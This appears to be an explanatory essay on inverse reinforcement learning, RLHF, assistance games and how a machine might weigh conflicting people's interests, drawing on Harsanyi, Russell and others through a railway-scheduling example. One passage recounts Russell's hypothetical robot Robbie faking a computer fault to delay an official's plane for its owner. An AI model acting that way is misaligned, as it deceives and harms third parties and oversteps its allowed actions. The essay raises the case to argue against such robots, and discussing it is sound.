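# Can inverse reinforcement learning infer how to weigh conflicting human interests?

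## How machines infer what people want, and what changes when people disagree

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a goal, expressed as a numerical reward, and trains a machine to maximise it. IRL starts with behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. Researchers have used it for self-driving vehicles, where even a cooperative driver would struggle to list everything she trades off. A closely related method, which learns from people's choices between pairs of options, is a standard step in training language models.

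These methods usually infer what one person wants, or treat a group as if it were one person. Suppose a railway company uses a program to schedule months of repairs on a stretch of track. If crews work at night, Ana can take her usual morning train, but the noise keeps Ben awake because his bedroom faces the line. If they work by day, Ben can sleep, but Ana has to take a slower replacement bus. The program could learn a lot about Ana's preferences from the trains she takes and the fares she pays, and about Ben's from his earplugs and complaints. Could it also learn from such data how much weight to give Ana's time relative to Ben's sleep?

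### From behaviour to reward

A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or state, that an agent can be in. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, usually discounting later rewards. The standard set-up also includes a list of possible actions and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

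Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked what an agent's reward function could be, given that its policy is already the best one for that function. A candidate reward function passes their test if, in every state, the agent's usual action earns at least as much long-run reward under that function as taking any other action once and then returning to the usual policy. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the rewards, so a computer can search the passing candidates with standard methods.

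Too many reward functions pass this test. A function that assigns zero to every state passes whatever Ana does, because every course of action earns zero and none beats hers. Even after watching her catch the same express every morning for a year, a program using this test alone could not rule out that she cares about nothing. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and suggested ways to choose among the functions that pass. One is to prefer the function that separates the agent's behaviour most sharply from the alternatives. Another, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains in plain language, is to prefer a function that is zero in all but a few states. These are sensible modelling choices, but they don't provide evidence about what Ana wants.

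Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified where the ambiguity comes from. Some of it comes from limited evidence. If only one train runs in the morning, an observer who sees Ana take it learns little about whether she values speed or a seat. Observing more varied situations removes this ambiguity, and Amin and Singh proved that a small number of well-chosen ones is enough if the experimenter has full control over how actions lead to outcomes. Two other ambiguities remain however many experiments are run. First, a constant reward, such as zero everywhere, still fits any behaviour. Second, multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change behaviour, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same incentives in different units. Amin and Singh regard this second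 ambiguity as superficial because an agent has no reason to care whether its reward comes in dollars or cents, which seems right for a single agent.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, still treat it as a practical problem that many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. They add that these functions can lead to different behaviour when the setting changes.

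### Noisy choices

Real people don't choose optimally every time, so most current work replaces the perfect agent with a noisy one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the model like this:

P(option c) = exp(beta × r(c)) / [sum of exp(beta × r(c′)) over every available option c′]

Here r is the reward, or utility, of an option, and beta is the rationality parameter. At beta = 0 the person chooses at random, and as beta grows they pick the best option more reliably. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) had earlier shown how to treat behaviour as statistical evidence, by starting with a prior probability for each possible reward function and updating it with each action the person takes. The noisy-choice formula supplies the likelihoods for this update.

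Jeon and colleagues' main point is that many kinds of behaviour can be treated as a choice among options. A demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have done, and switching a robot off is a choice against letting it carry on. Shoes lined up at the front door are also evidence of what someone wants, because somebody took the trouble to line them up. To use this evidence, the modeller has to specify the person's options and which machine behaviour each one corresponds to.

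As Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, a program can misread people's preferences if it is wrong about the options they had. Suppose the scheduling program has data showing that Ben has lived beside the line for ten years. If it assumes he could have moved, it will infer that noise hardly bothers him. If he couldn't afford to move, that inference is badly wrong, but it will still look like knowledge of his preferences.

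The noisy model rules out the all-zero reward. If Ana cared about nothing, she would pick trains at random, and she doesn't. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes this point against the common claim that IRL is always hopeless. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) goes further, showing that under noisy choice, an observer who sees someone act on the same reward under two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover that reward up to a constant.

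If the express is worth 2 units more to Ana than the slow train and beta = 1, she takes the express on about 88% of mornings under the formula. If it is worth only 1 unit more but beta = 2, the result is the same. Her choices determine only the product of beta and the difference in reward, not either number separately. The unit of any recovered reward therefore depends on how much noise the modeller assumed.

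*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that nobody can estimate beta without a calibration reward, meaning a case where the reward is already known. Researchers usually set beta to a fixed value instead. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a May 2026 paper, still describes this as standard, though it proposes varying beta to discount biased answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions the formula itself. It points to rival models of noisy choice, which marketing researchers use widely, and argues that inferring human values accurately will take a richer account of how people fall short of rationality.

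### Comparisons, and how RLHF uses them

Demonstrations are no help when nobody can perform the task. It is often easier to show a person two results and ask which is better. Fitting a reward function to such answers is preference learning, and its usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

This is the noisy-choice formula with two options and beta set to 1. Only the gap between r(A) and r(B) matters. A gap of zero gives even odds, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the formula to the Elo rating system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of each player's chance of winning.

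Their paper set out the loop now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An agent acts in a simulated world. Contractors watch pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and say which they prefer, typically within five seconds. Training adjusts the scores of a neural network, the reward model, to make those answers as probable as possible. The agent then trains to earn high scores, and clips of its new behaviour go back to the contractors. About an hour of human feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand.

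Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, because they make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. They also rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread, noting that the comparisons do not determine where zero falls on the reward scale. This rescaling is routine when there is only one reward function to maximise.

The approach is much the same for language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes the standard reward model as a language model with a small added layer that turns a whole answer into one number. Training raises that number for the answers people preferred and lowers it for the ones they rejected.

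### Assistance games

In the methods described so far, the machine learns what a person wants by watching them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is the wrong model for a helpful machine, for two reasons. First, a robot that watches a person in the morning and infers a desire for coffee should get coffee for the person, not want coffee itself. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently, as if no one were watching, teaches the robot less than someone who slows down, explains, and points out where the spare beans are.

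Their alternative, the cooperative IRL game, or assistance game, has two players: a robot and its principal, the human on whose behalf it acts. At the start the human learns her own reward function, while the robot has only a prior, a set of probabilities over what that function might be. The human knows this prior too. Each then sees what the other does, and at every step both receive the same reward, which the human's function determines.

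The robot scores well only if the human does, so it has an incentive to learn what she wants by watching her, asking her, or trying something and seeing how she reacts. Nobody has to program it separately to seek this information. The human also has a reason to teach the robot.

An example in the paper shows why a person may do better by choosing actions that inform the robot than by maximizing her immediate reward. She wants some mixture of paperclips and staples, and can make two items while the robot watches. The robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Considering only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would then infer that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth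 50, so she gives up 0.02 to gain about 4. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever her value for a paperclip is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, and the robot infers from that choice that her value is in this range. A robot that assumed she was maximizing only the value of her own two items would misread her choice.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, admired cooperative inverse reinforcement learning but thought it skipped the hard parts. Somebody still has to choose the prior over reward functions, so the problem of specifying a reward becomes the problem of specifying a prior. The game also assumes that the human knows her own reward function, in which case she could give it to the machine directly.

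Even with these gaps, the assistance game gives a clear account of what the scheduling program should do if Ana were its only principal. The program would only need to learn whether she minds the bus and act on what it learned.

### What Ben adds

Both papers mention that a machine might serve more than one person, but leave the problem to others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest, as an interesting extension, a robot that serves a group whose members may have competing objectives. Leike and colleagues say that whose preferences a machine should follow, and how it should trade them off, are questions outside the scope of their paper, "despite their obvious importance".

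Even if the methods above recovered Ana's and Ben's utility functions perfectly, the program still couldn't pick a schedule. A utility function assigns numbers that represent a person's preferences over outcomes and over gambles between them. The first two rows of this table give invented utilities, and the last two rows describe the same people with Ben's utility measured in a unit one third the size.

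| Schedule | Ana | Ben | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night repair | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Day repair | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Night repair, Ben in smaller units | 10 | 6 | 16 | 6 |
| Day repair, Ben in smaller units | 4 | 18 | 22 | 4 |

In the first two rows, a program that maximises the sum of utilities repairs the track at night, because the total is 12 at night and 10 by day. A program that maximises the utility of whoever is worse off repairs it by day, because that minimum is 4 by day and 2 at night. Both programs have the same data and the same correct estimates of Ana's and Ben's utilities, but they use different aggregation rules, the formulas that combine many people's utilities into one verdict.

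In the last two rows both verdicts flip, so the sum favours day repair and the minimum favours night. Ben himself has not changed. He makes the same choices as before, and in the noisy-choice model they have the same probabilities, provided his beta falls to a third of its old value. The choice of unit, such as dollars or cents, which Amin and Singh could ignore, now decides who gets to sleep. The program lacks a common scale that sets the size of Ben's unit relative to Ana's. Supplying one means making an interpersonal comparison, a claim that one person gains or loses more than another does.

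How much the program must compare Ana's numbers with Ben's depends on its rule. A sum needs only the relative size of their units, because adding a constant to all of Ben's numbers raises the totals for both schedules equally. The minimum also needs a common zero. If we add 10 to both of Ben's original numbers, the sum still picks night repair, but the minimum switches to it, because Ana is now worse off than Ben on either schedule. A vote needs no scale. One Ana and one Ben tie, but three Bens outvote one Ana, even if night repair would barely disturb them and Ana would lose her job without it.

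The last missing item is a welfare weight for each person, the number by which the program multiplies that person's utility before combining it with the others'. In the original numbers, night repair raises Ana's utility by 6 and lowers Ben's by 4. Night repair therefore gives the higher weighted sum as long as Ben's weight is less than one and a half times Ana's.

Scale is how much Ben has at stake compared with Ana, and weight is how much his stake ought to count. They are easy to confuse because only their product affects the sum. Tripling Ben's weight has the same effect as measuring his stake in units a third the size. Someone might think Ben's loss is no bigger than Ana's gain and still want to count it for more, because he lived there before the line opened, or because sleep is a need and a quick commute is a convenience. Somebody else might give the two equal weight and insist that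 broken sleep hurts more than a slow bus. The schedule alone wouldn't show which of them had programmed it. Giving people equal weight is also a moral position, probably a good one, and it has no definite meaning until someone has fixed the scale.

### Two questions, and four answers to them

Whether a machine can learn to weigh conflicting interests therefore depends partly on whether any amount of data on what people do and say could determine the scale, the weights and the rule. Some results on this identification question are mathematical proofs about what behaviour can't identify, and others concern how people act once they realise their answers will affect the weights.

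The other question would remain even if the data were perfect. Suppose the railway surveys the whole town and finds that 70% of people think a night's sleep should count for twice as much as a quick commute. The program has now learned what people think the weights should be. To conclude what the program should do, we need a further claim, perhaps that a railway ought to follow the settled opinion of the town it serves. This is a bridging premise, a moral claim that links facts about what people want or believe to a conclusion about what should be done. Ana might reject this premise, and the survey can't show that she is mistaken.

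There are four competing views on these questions. The first is that a machine should learn each person's preferences and add them up. Its defenders draw on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about when a social ranking must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The second is that a machine can learn the weights themselves from people's moral judgements about cases like Ana and Ben's. The third, held by critics of the first two, is that even a complete account of people's desires cannot settle what they owe each other. The fourth is that the weights should come from a procedure that Ana and Ben could both accept as fair, whatever a machine might infer about either of them.

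## The view that machines should learn each person's preferences and add them up

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, co-wrote the first algorithms for IRL and the paper on assistance games. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) argues that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, which it learns about from human behaviour. He first sets out his proposal for one person, Harriet, and her robot, Robbie. For machines whose actions affect many people, he suggests that the machine learn what each person wants and maximise the sum.

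### A model for each person

Russell argues that a machine can learn to predict what each person wants without anyone giving it a set of values. This is his reply to the common objection that cultures and individuals disagree about values, so there is no correct set to put into a machine. A robot in a vegetarian household has to predict that the family won't want meat, but it needs no view of its own about meat. The same robot could cook steak for neighbors who eat meat.

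In principle, he says, a machine could keep a separate predictive model for each of eight billion people. This is less work than it sounds, because machines can share what they learn and people's preferences have a lot in common. A robot delivered to a Green Party household in Berkeley can start by predicting that the owner composts and eats vegetarian dinners, then revise that prediction if the owner behaves differently.

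Russell concludes that a robot has to take account of people other than its owner, and that giving equal weight to everyone's preferences is one plausible way to do it. He imagines a robot, Robbie, that serves only its owner, Harriet. She has forgotten her anniversary dinner and arranged to meet the secretary-general that evening, so Robbie fakes a computer fault that delays the secretary-general's plane. Making Harriet liable for what Robbie does would only give the robot a reason to avoid detection, and many other ways of putting her ahead of other people, such as cutting in line at the supermarket, are legal.

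Many people find this standard too demanding for human beings, who have lives and rights of their own. Russell thinks machines are different because we would expect a robot to sacrifice itself to save others, which we don't expect of ordinary people. He also denies that a machine that adds up consequences would disregard moral rules. He argues that killing one person for organs that would save five would make life intolerably insecure for everyone, so a utilitarian machine wouldn't consider it. And if people are upset when someone breaks a rule they believe in, the machine would count their distress as a consequence, though not with infinite weight.

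Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, wrote that people hold too many incompatible outlooks for anyone to align a machine with all of them. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels printed Russell's reply that adding up people's utilities already accounts for this variety. If an action affects only Chinese people, the machine follows their preferences, and likewise for Americans. If it affects both groups and they want different things, trade-offs are unavoidable, whether a machine, the United Nations, or God decides.

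This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to avoid the problem by leaving the decision to people. The railway has to repair its track at some hour, and a human scheduler also trades Ana's journey against Ben's sleep, probably without writing down the weights. But the reply doesn't show which trade-off is right.

Russell added that if someone's religious belief requires killing you, your right to life always takes precedence, which puts an upper limit on the weight a machine should give to such beliefs. I suspect nearly everyone agrees, but simply adding up preferences sets no such limit. If enough believers wanted the killing badly enough, their combined gain would exceed the victim's loss. Someone has to impose the limit separately, based on a judgement about rights.

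Russell told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that one machine serving one person is a fairly straightforward problem, and that the complications come with many people. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he lists how to decide for more than one person among the open questions. He favours adding up people's preferences mainly because of a theorem.

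### Harsanyi's theorem

By the middle of the twentieth century, many economists had abandoned the idea that social welfare is a sum of individual utilities, because they doubted that anyone could measure and compare utilities. Abram Bergson had proposed that social welfare could be any function of economic and social facts, with its form depending on the values of whoever was judging. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), John Harsanyi started from this proposal and argued that a few modest conditions imply that social welfare is a sum of individual utilities after all. His argument for summing was new; Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted.

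The theorem has three main conditions:

1. Each person's preferences over gambles fit expected utility. We can give every outcome a number for that person, multiply each number by the outcome's probability, and find that she always prefers the gamble with the higher total.
2. The social ranking, meaning the one the machine acts on, fits expected utility too.
3. If every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is the social ranking.

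It also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. It follows that the social ranking must maximise a weighted sum:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + a constant

Here u₁ is the first person's utility function and a₁ is her weight. The three conditions alone permit zero or negative weights. To make every weight positive, we must also require that any change that benefits someone and harms nobody is an improvement.

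The railway example shows why the conditions require a sum. Let both people's utilities and the social value be 0 in the worst case, where Ana has to use the bus and Ben can't sleep. Ana's utility is 1 if she gets her usual train, and Ben's is 1 if he gets quiet nights. Suppose the railway offers a compromise in which work stops at midnight and trains start late. Ana thinks this is exactly as good as a 30% chance of her usual train, so it is worth 0.3 to her. Ben thinks it is exactly as good as a 50% chance of quiet nights, so it is worth 0.5 to him.

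The compromise can be compared with a lottery that has a 30% chance that Ana gets her train and Ben gets the noise, a 50% chance that Ben gets quiet and Ana gets the bus, and a 20% chance of the worst case for both. Ana is indifferent between the compromise and this lottery because each is worth 0.3 to her, and Ben is indifferent because each is worth 0.5 to him. The social ranking must therefore rank the two equally, by the third condition. The lottery's social value is 0.3a + 0.5b by the second condition, where a is the social value of satisfying Ana alone and b is the social value of satisfying Ben alone. The compromise therefore has the same social value, which is a weighted sum of their utilities. The same steps work for other plans, after mixing in a chance of the worst case where the probabilities would otherwise add up to more than 100%.

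The argument does not determine a and b. A machine meets every condition whether it counts Ana and Ben equally or counts Ana a million times as much as Ben. As before, the weights also depend on the units in which we measure each person's utility.

The theorem does exclude some rules, including maximising the utility of whoever is worse off. Satisfying only Ana or only Ben leaves the other with 0, but a fair coin toss between these outcomes gives each an expected utility of 0.5. If the machine compares the lowest expected utilities, it will rank the toss above both of its possible outcomes, which violates expected utility theory.

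The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that this counts against the theorem, because tossing a coin is better than handing the prize to Ana. A defender can answer that if the toss does Ben some good, such as making him feel less cheated, his utility should already include that benefit. Diamond's supporters will say the toss is fairer however Ben feels about it. The two sides disagree about the second condition, and more data on Ben's feelings would not resolve that.

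### Equal weights and what they weigh

Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. Applied to the town, the argument has an observer choose a schedule without knowing which resident she will be. She has an equal chance of being each one, with that resident's circumstances and tastes, so she has to consider what the noise would be like for Ben with his hearing, not hers. Harsanyi argued that a rational observer would maximise her expected utility, which here is the average utility of the residents. When the population is fixed, the schedule with the highest average also has the highest sum.

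The observer's choice therefore depends on the units of Ben's utility, just as the sum did. She chooses night repair with the railway's original numbers and day repair when Ben's utility is in smaller units. She needs to know how being Ben compares with being Ana before she can choose.

The equal weights come from her equal chances of being Ana or Ben. Harsanyi assumed equal chances because he thought moral judgement should be impartial, and many people would agree. Someone who thinks Ben should count for more because he lived there before the line opened would reject that assumption without being wrong about anyone's preferences.

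Amartya Sen raised another objection in the 1970s, which John Weymark developed in 1991. The utilities in the theorem represent people's preferences over gambles, and they may not measure how well people's lives are going. Suppose Ana and Ben are both cautious, so that each one's utility for gambles is the square root of his or her well-being. One plan gives Ana a well-being of 100 and Ben 0, and another gives them 36 each. A traditional utilitarian adds up well-being and picks the first plan, because its total is 100 and the second plan's is 72. Harsanyi's formula with equal weights picks the second plan, because it adds up the theorem's utilities, which total 10 under the first plan and 12 under the second.

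Defenders of Harsanyi can reply that the gambles a person would accept are the best measure we have of how much something matters to them. If Ben would risk a lot for quiet nights, they matter a lot to him, and it isn't obvious what else "twice as good for Ben" could mean. I find this fairly persuasive, but it means that part of the theorem's support for adding up well-being comes from how we define well-being.

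This objection may apply to Russell even though he wants to satisfy preferences and doesn't say what well-being is. When he discusses comparisons between people, he asks how intense a pinprick or a lollipop is in Alice's experience. If he means that the machine should add up these intensities, Harsanyi's theorem doesn't show that he is right.

### Kind Bob and selfish Alice

People's preferences often include what happens to others. Russell splits a person's utility into her own well-being, such as her shelter and safety, and her concern for other people's. He uses two people called Alice and Bob. Alice's caring factor, C_AB, says how much a unit of Bob's well-being matters to her compared with a unit of her own, and C_BA does the same for Bob:

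Alice's utility = Alice's well-being + C_AB × Bob's well-being

Bob's utility = Bob's well-being + C_BA × Alice's well-being

Adding the two gives the quantity that Robbie maximises:

Sum = (1 + C_BA) × Alice's well-being + (1 + C_AB) × Bob's well-being

When the machine gives both utilities equal weight, Alice's well-being counts once because she wants it, and again to the extent that Bob wants it for her. Suppose Alice is selfish, so C_AB = 0, while Bob cares about her half as much as he cares about himself, so C_BA = 0.5. Alice's well-being then has a weight of 1.5 and Bob's has a weight of 1, because he cares about her and she doesn't care about him.

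If Robbie has 13 hours of help to share between Alice and Bob, and each person's well-being is the square root of the hours received, the sum of their utilities is highest when Alice gets 9 hours and Bob gets 4. Alice's well-being and utility are then both 3. Bob's well-being is 2, but his utility is 3.5 because he also enjoys Alice's good fortune, which adds half of her well-being to his own. This fits Russell's expectation that Bob will typically end up with less well-being but may be happier overall.

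Russell anticipates the charge that this is grossly unfair. He replies that if Bob would resent the outcome, the model is missing a term for resentment, and once we add it, Robbie will take it into account. The simple model has no such term, so in that model Bob is at peace with the outcome. Russell adds that Bob would resist any transfer from Alice to himself, because it would reduce his overall happiness. To readers who find this unrealistic, he suggests imagining that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter.

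The point about resentment is reasonable, but the claim about transfers doesn't follow from Russell's equations. Moving one hour from Alice to Bob raises his utility from 3.5 to about 3.65, and if he divided the hours himself, he would keep four fifths of them. Bob gives Alice's well-being half the weight of his own, but the sum of their utilities gives it one and a half times the weight of his, because it also includes Alice's interest in herself.

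The same thing happens with the newborn. A father who cares twice as much about his daughter's well-being as about his own would weigh them 2 to 1, but the sum weighs them 3 to 1. At the division that maximises the sum, Bob would turn down a little more help only if the product of his and Alice's caring factors were greater than 1. If Alice's factor is zero, so is the product, and Bob would want more help. He therefore has a complaint in Russell's model even if he feels no resentment and doesn't care about equality.

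We could remove Alice's advantage by giving Bob's utility twice the weight of hers, which makes their well-being count equally. Harsanyi's theorem permits this just as it permits equal weights on their utilities. But we would be giving Bob extra weight to stop his kindness counting against him, and disregarding his wish that Alice should do well. I think that would be fairer, but we would still be deciding which of Bob's preferences should affect the outcome, and we can't infer that decision from his behaviour.

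### Malice and envy

A caring factor can also be negative. Suppose C_AB = −0.5, so Alice gains from Bob's misery, and Bob is indifferent to her. The sum gives Alice's well-being a weight of 1 and Bob's a weight of 0.5, so his suffering counts half as much because she enjoys it.

Russell reports that Harsanyi wanted to leave out of the sum any preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, on the grounds that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt somebody else. Russell agrees that designers may put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" here.

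I think it's right to exclude sadism, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't require it. Alice's preferences about Bob can be as consistent as her preferences about trains. In this example, ignoring her malice has the same effect as keeping both utilities intact and raising the weight on Bob's to 1.5. The theorem permits both that weight and equal weights, and gives no reason to choose between them. The reason to choose 1.5 is the moral premise that nobody should have to help with cruelty. Harsanyi also held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for her, so he needed this extra premise to explain why Alice's wants don't always count.

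Envy is a harder problem than sadism. Russell thinks it is much more common, and he shows that envy and pride have the same mathematical effect as malice, because envious people gain when others lose. He repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

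Harsanyi would exclude envy along with the rest. Russell is more hesitant, because pride and envy may be bound up with self-respect. He also points out that envy may be hard to separate from caring. In his notes, envy lowers a person's utility in proportion to how far the other person is ahead. Suppose one version of Alice has a caring factor of 0.6 and an envy factor of 0.2. Her utility is 1.2 times her own well-being plus 0.4 times Bob's. A second version feels no envy and has a caring factor of one third. Both would give up one unit of their own well-being to get Bob three, so they behave alike on choices like this. To ignore envy, a machine would need to use a caring factor of 0.6 for the first Alice and one third for the second, but it couldn't tell from these choices which one it was serving.

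### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities, but Russell notes that even siblings don't. He imagines the robot Robbie looking after two children. Alice wants to go to the movies and is sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. Robbie can please them both by promising the movies if it rains and the beach if it doesn't, because each child expects to get their way.

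In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied a machine that serves two principals over many decisions. They call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other, with each judging by their own beliefs. They proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal only if the machine uses each principal's own beliefs to estimate how much a decision benefits that principal, and shifts the weights between them as events unfold. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), an earlier version of the result, gives the rule for this shift, which is to multiply each principal's initial weight by the probability that principal gave to what the machine has since observed.

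Suppose Alice gives rain a 90% chance, Bob gives it 10%, and each starts with a weight of 0.5. If it rains, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. If it is sunny, the ratio is 1 to 9. If Alice and Bob had given the same forecast, the machine would have multiplied both weights by the same number, and the ratio would have stayed at 1 to 1.

The proof treats the machine as if it were unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one, events follow Alice's beliefs and her utility determines the machine's score, and in the other the same is true of Bob's beliefs and utility. Rain is evidence that the machine is in Alice's world, so the machine then gives her utility more weight.

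The shift also affects decisions after the outing. After a rainy day, Robbie has to choose a dinner. Alice would gain 1 unit from pizza, and Bob would gain 5 from curry. Alice's gain counts as 9 and Bob's as 5, so they have pizza, even though Bob would gain more from curry. The children had in effect bet their say in later decisions on the weather. This looked like a good deal to both of them beforehand, because each thought the other would probably lose influence.

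Whether the bet is fair depends partly on why Bob was wrong. Some people predict less accurately because they have had less schooling or been lied to, and under this rule they would lose influence over decisions unrelated to their mistake. It is also odd to rely on an agreement that exists only because the two sides disagree about the facts. If Alice and Bob had pooled what they knew about the weather, they might not have wanted the deal. Critch and Russell's theorem describes what a machine has to do if nobody is to miss out on an improvement by their own judgment. It doesn't establish whether people's own judgment is the right standard when they have been misinformed. It also allows any starting weights, so somebody still had to choose the 1 to 1 ratio used before the rain.

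### Utility monsters and needy strangers

If one person got a thousand times as much utility from everything as anyone else, a machine that maximises total utility would give that person other people's food and houses for as long as each transfer raised the total. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced this "utility monster" in 1974 to argue that maximising the sum would be wrong even if we could compare people's utilities perfectly.

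Russell says humans are already utility monsters compared with rats and bacteria, which we give little weight in public policy. One response he considers is to treat everyone as having the same scale, even if their actual scales differ. For example, we could set immediate death at 0 and the happiest possible life at 1 for each person. No one could then claim a thousand times more than anyone else, but only because this method ignores any difference in how intensely people feel.

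Russell is more hopeful about comparing real people. He suspects that their scales don't usually differ by very large factors and that machines can learn about them by observation. If he is right about the size of the differences, we needn't worry much about utility monsters among humans. But even small differences can change ordinary decisions. In the railway example, night repair is no longer the better schedule if Ben's units are more than one and a half times as large as we assumed.

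Russell also worries that nobody would buy a robot that gave everyone equal weight. In his example, Harriet comes home hungry after a long day and asks her robot, Robbie, for dinner. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Harriet may be proud of Robbie, but she has paid a lot for a robot that left her without dinner. If nobody bought such robots, the scheme would benefit no one.

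He answers that Robbie will need some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps depending on what she paid for him. Society may have to compensate her if it wants Robbie to help other people as well. He also expects robots to coordinate so that they don't all go to Somalia at once, which might let Robbie stay and cook.

This makes it more likely that someone will buy the robot, but the weights are no longer equal. If loyalty rises with price, people who can afford expensive robots will get more weight, and nothing in Harsanyi's argument for impartiality supports that. The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2020 review, *Russell’s Human Compatible*, that any extra weight on Harriet could bring back the stealing and line-cutting that led Russell to reject loyal robots. For example, if Robbie counts Harriet's time ten times as much as anyone else's, he will push ahead of nine people to save her a minute,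 even if each of them loses a minute.

Hanson thinks loyal robots would be less dangerous than Russell suggests, because if nearly everyone had one, other people's robots would watch for cheating and coordinate to discourage it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the book in his *Alignment Newsletter*, similarly argues that people already penalise one another for breaking social norms, and that this might scale up once everyone has a capable machine. He thinks the outcome depends on whether AI does more to help people break norms or to help others catch and punish them. If it mostly helps with enforcement, Harriet could have a robot that puts her first without letting her override everyone else's interests, and there would be less need to build machines that add up everyone's preferences.

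## The view that the weights can be learned from people's own moral judgements

Russell's proposal leaves somebody to choose the weights, whether they are equal, tilted towards a robot's owner, or lower for malicious wishes. Other researchers think a machine could learn the weights too, because people weigh one another's interests every day. A mother divides an afternoon between two children, a judge divides a house between a divorcing couple, doctors decide who gets the next free bed, and voters back taxes that cost their neighbours more than themselves. If ordinary choices are evidence of what people want, these are also evidence of how much weight they think other people's interests should get.

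The railway may have such data too. Suppose Carla, who has always drawn up its repair schedule by hand, has settled dozens of disputes like the one between Ana and Ben. A program could infer from her decisions how she weighs journeys against sleep, and schedule the next repair as she would.

### Weights on kin, friends and strangers

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) developed a detailed model of this kind in *Learning a commonsense moral theory* to explain how children learn, from a few scattered examples, what people owe each other. A child keeps meeting new people, so she can't learn a separate rule for each one. They proposed that she learns how much weight adults put on a few kinds of relationship, then applies those weights to everybody.

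In the model, a person i acts on this utility function:

Utility of i = (1 − γ) × i's welfare + γ × [sum over every other person j of α(i, j) × j's welfare]

α(i, j) = φ(i, j) + the weights of all the relationships that hold between i and j

Here γ (gamma) is how much i cares about other people overall, and α (alpha) is how much of that care goes to j. The model has six weights that add up to 1. One is on the self, and γ is the sum of the other five, which are on kin, members of one's own group, all people, particular friends who return favours, and members of a wider cooperative community. The last term, φ (phi), covers any personal attachment that these relationships don't explain. Russell's caring factors also measure how much one person values another's welfare, but this model breaks each factor down into reasons that carry over to new people.

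Suppose Carla's weights are 0.5 on herself, 0.3 on kin and 0.2 on all people. Her brother is both kin and a person, so his α is 0.5, while a stranger's is 0.2. If she can help only one of them, she will give her brother 10 units of welfare rather than give a stranger 15. She will help the stranger instead if he would gain more than 25 units.

An observer can reverse this reasoning to infer the weights from people's choices. If Carla favours her brother when he would gain 10 and a stranger 15, but favours the stranger when the stranger would gain 30, her brother probably counts for between 1.5 and 3 times as much as a stranger. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use the noisy-choice formula to allow for mistakes, and update the probability of each set of weights as more choices come in. They also assume that members of a group have similar weights, so the observer can learn about Carla by watching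 her colleagues, and can guess how she would treat a cousin who has never appeared in the data.

They tested the method on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. In some decisions, a person could accept a loss to give someone else a larger benefit. In others, the person chose which of two people to help. The learner observed 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, mostly by its own relatives and group. It soon recovered their weights accurately, but its estimates of the other group's weights remained uncertain. It also quickly identified who belonged to the cooperative community, but was slower and less accurate at identifying which pairs were friends.

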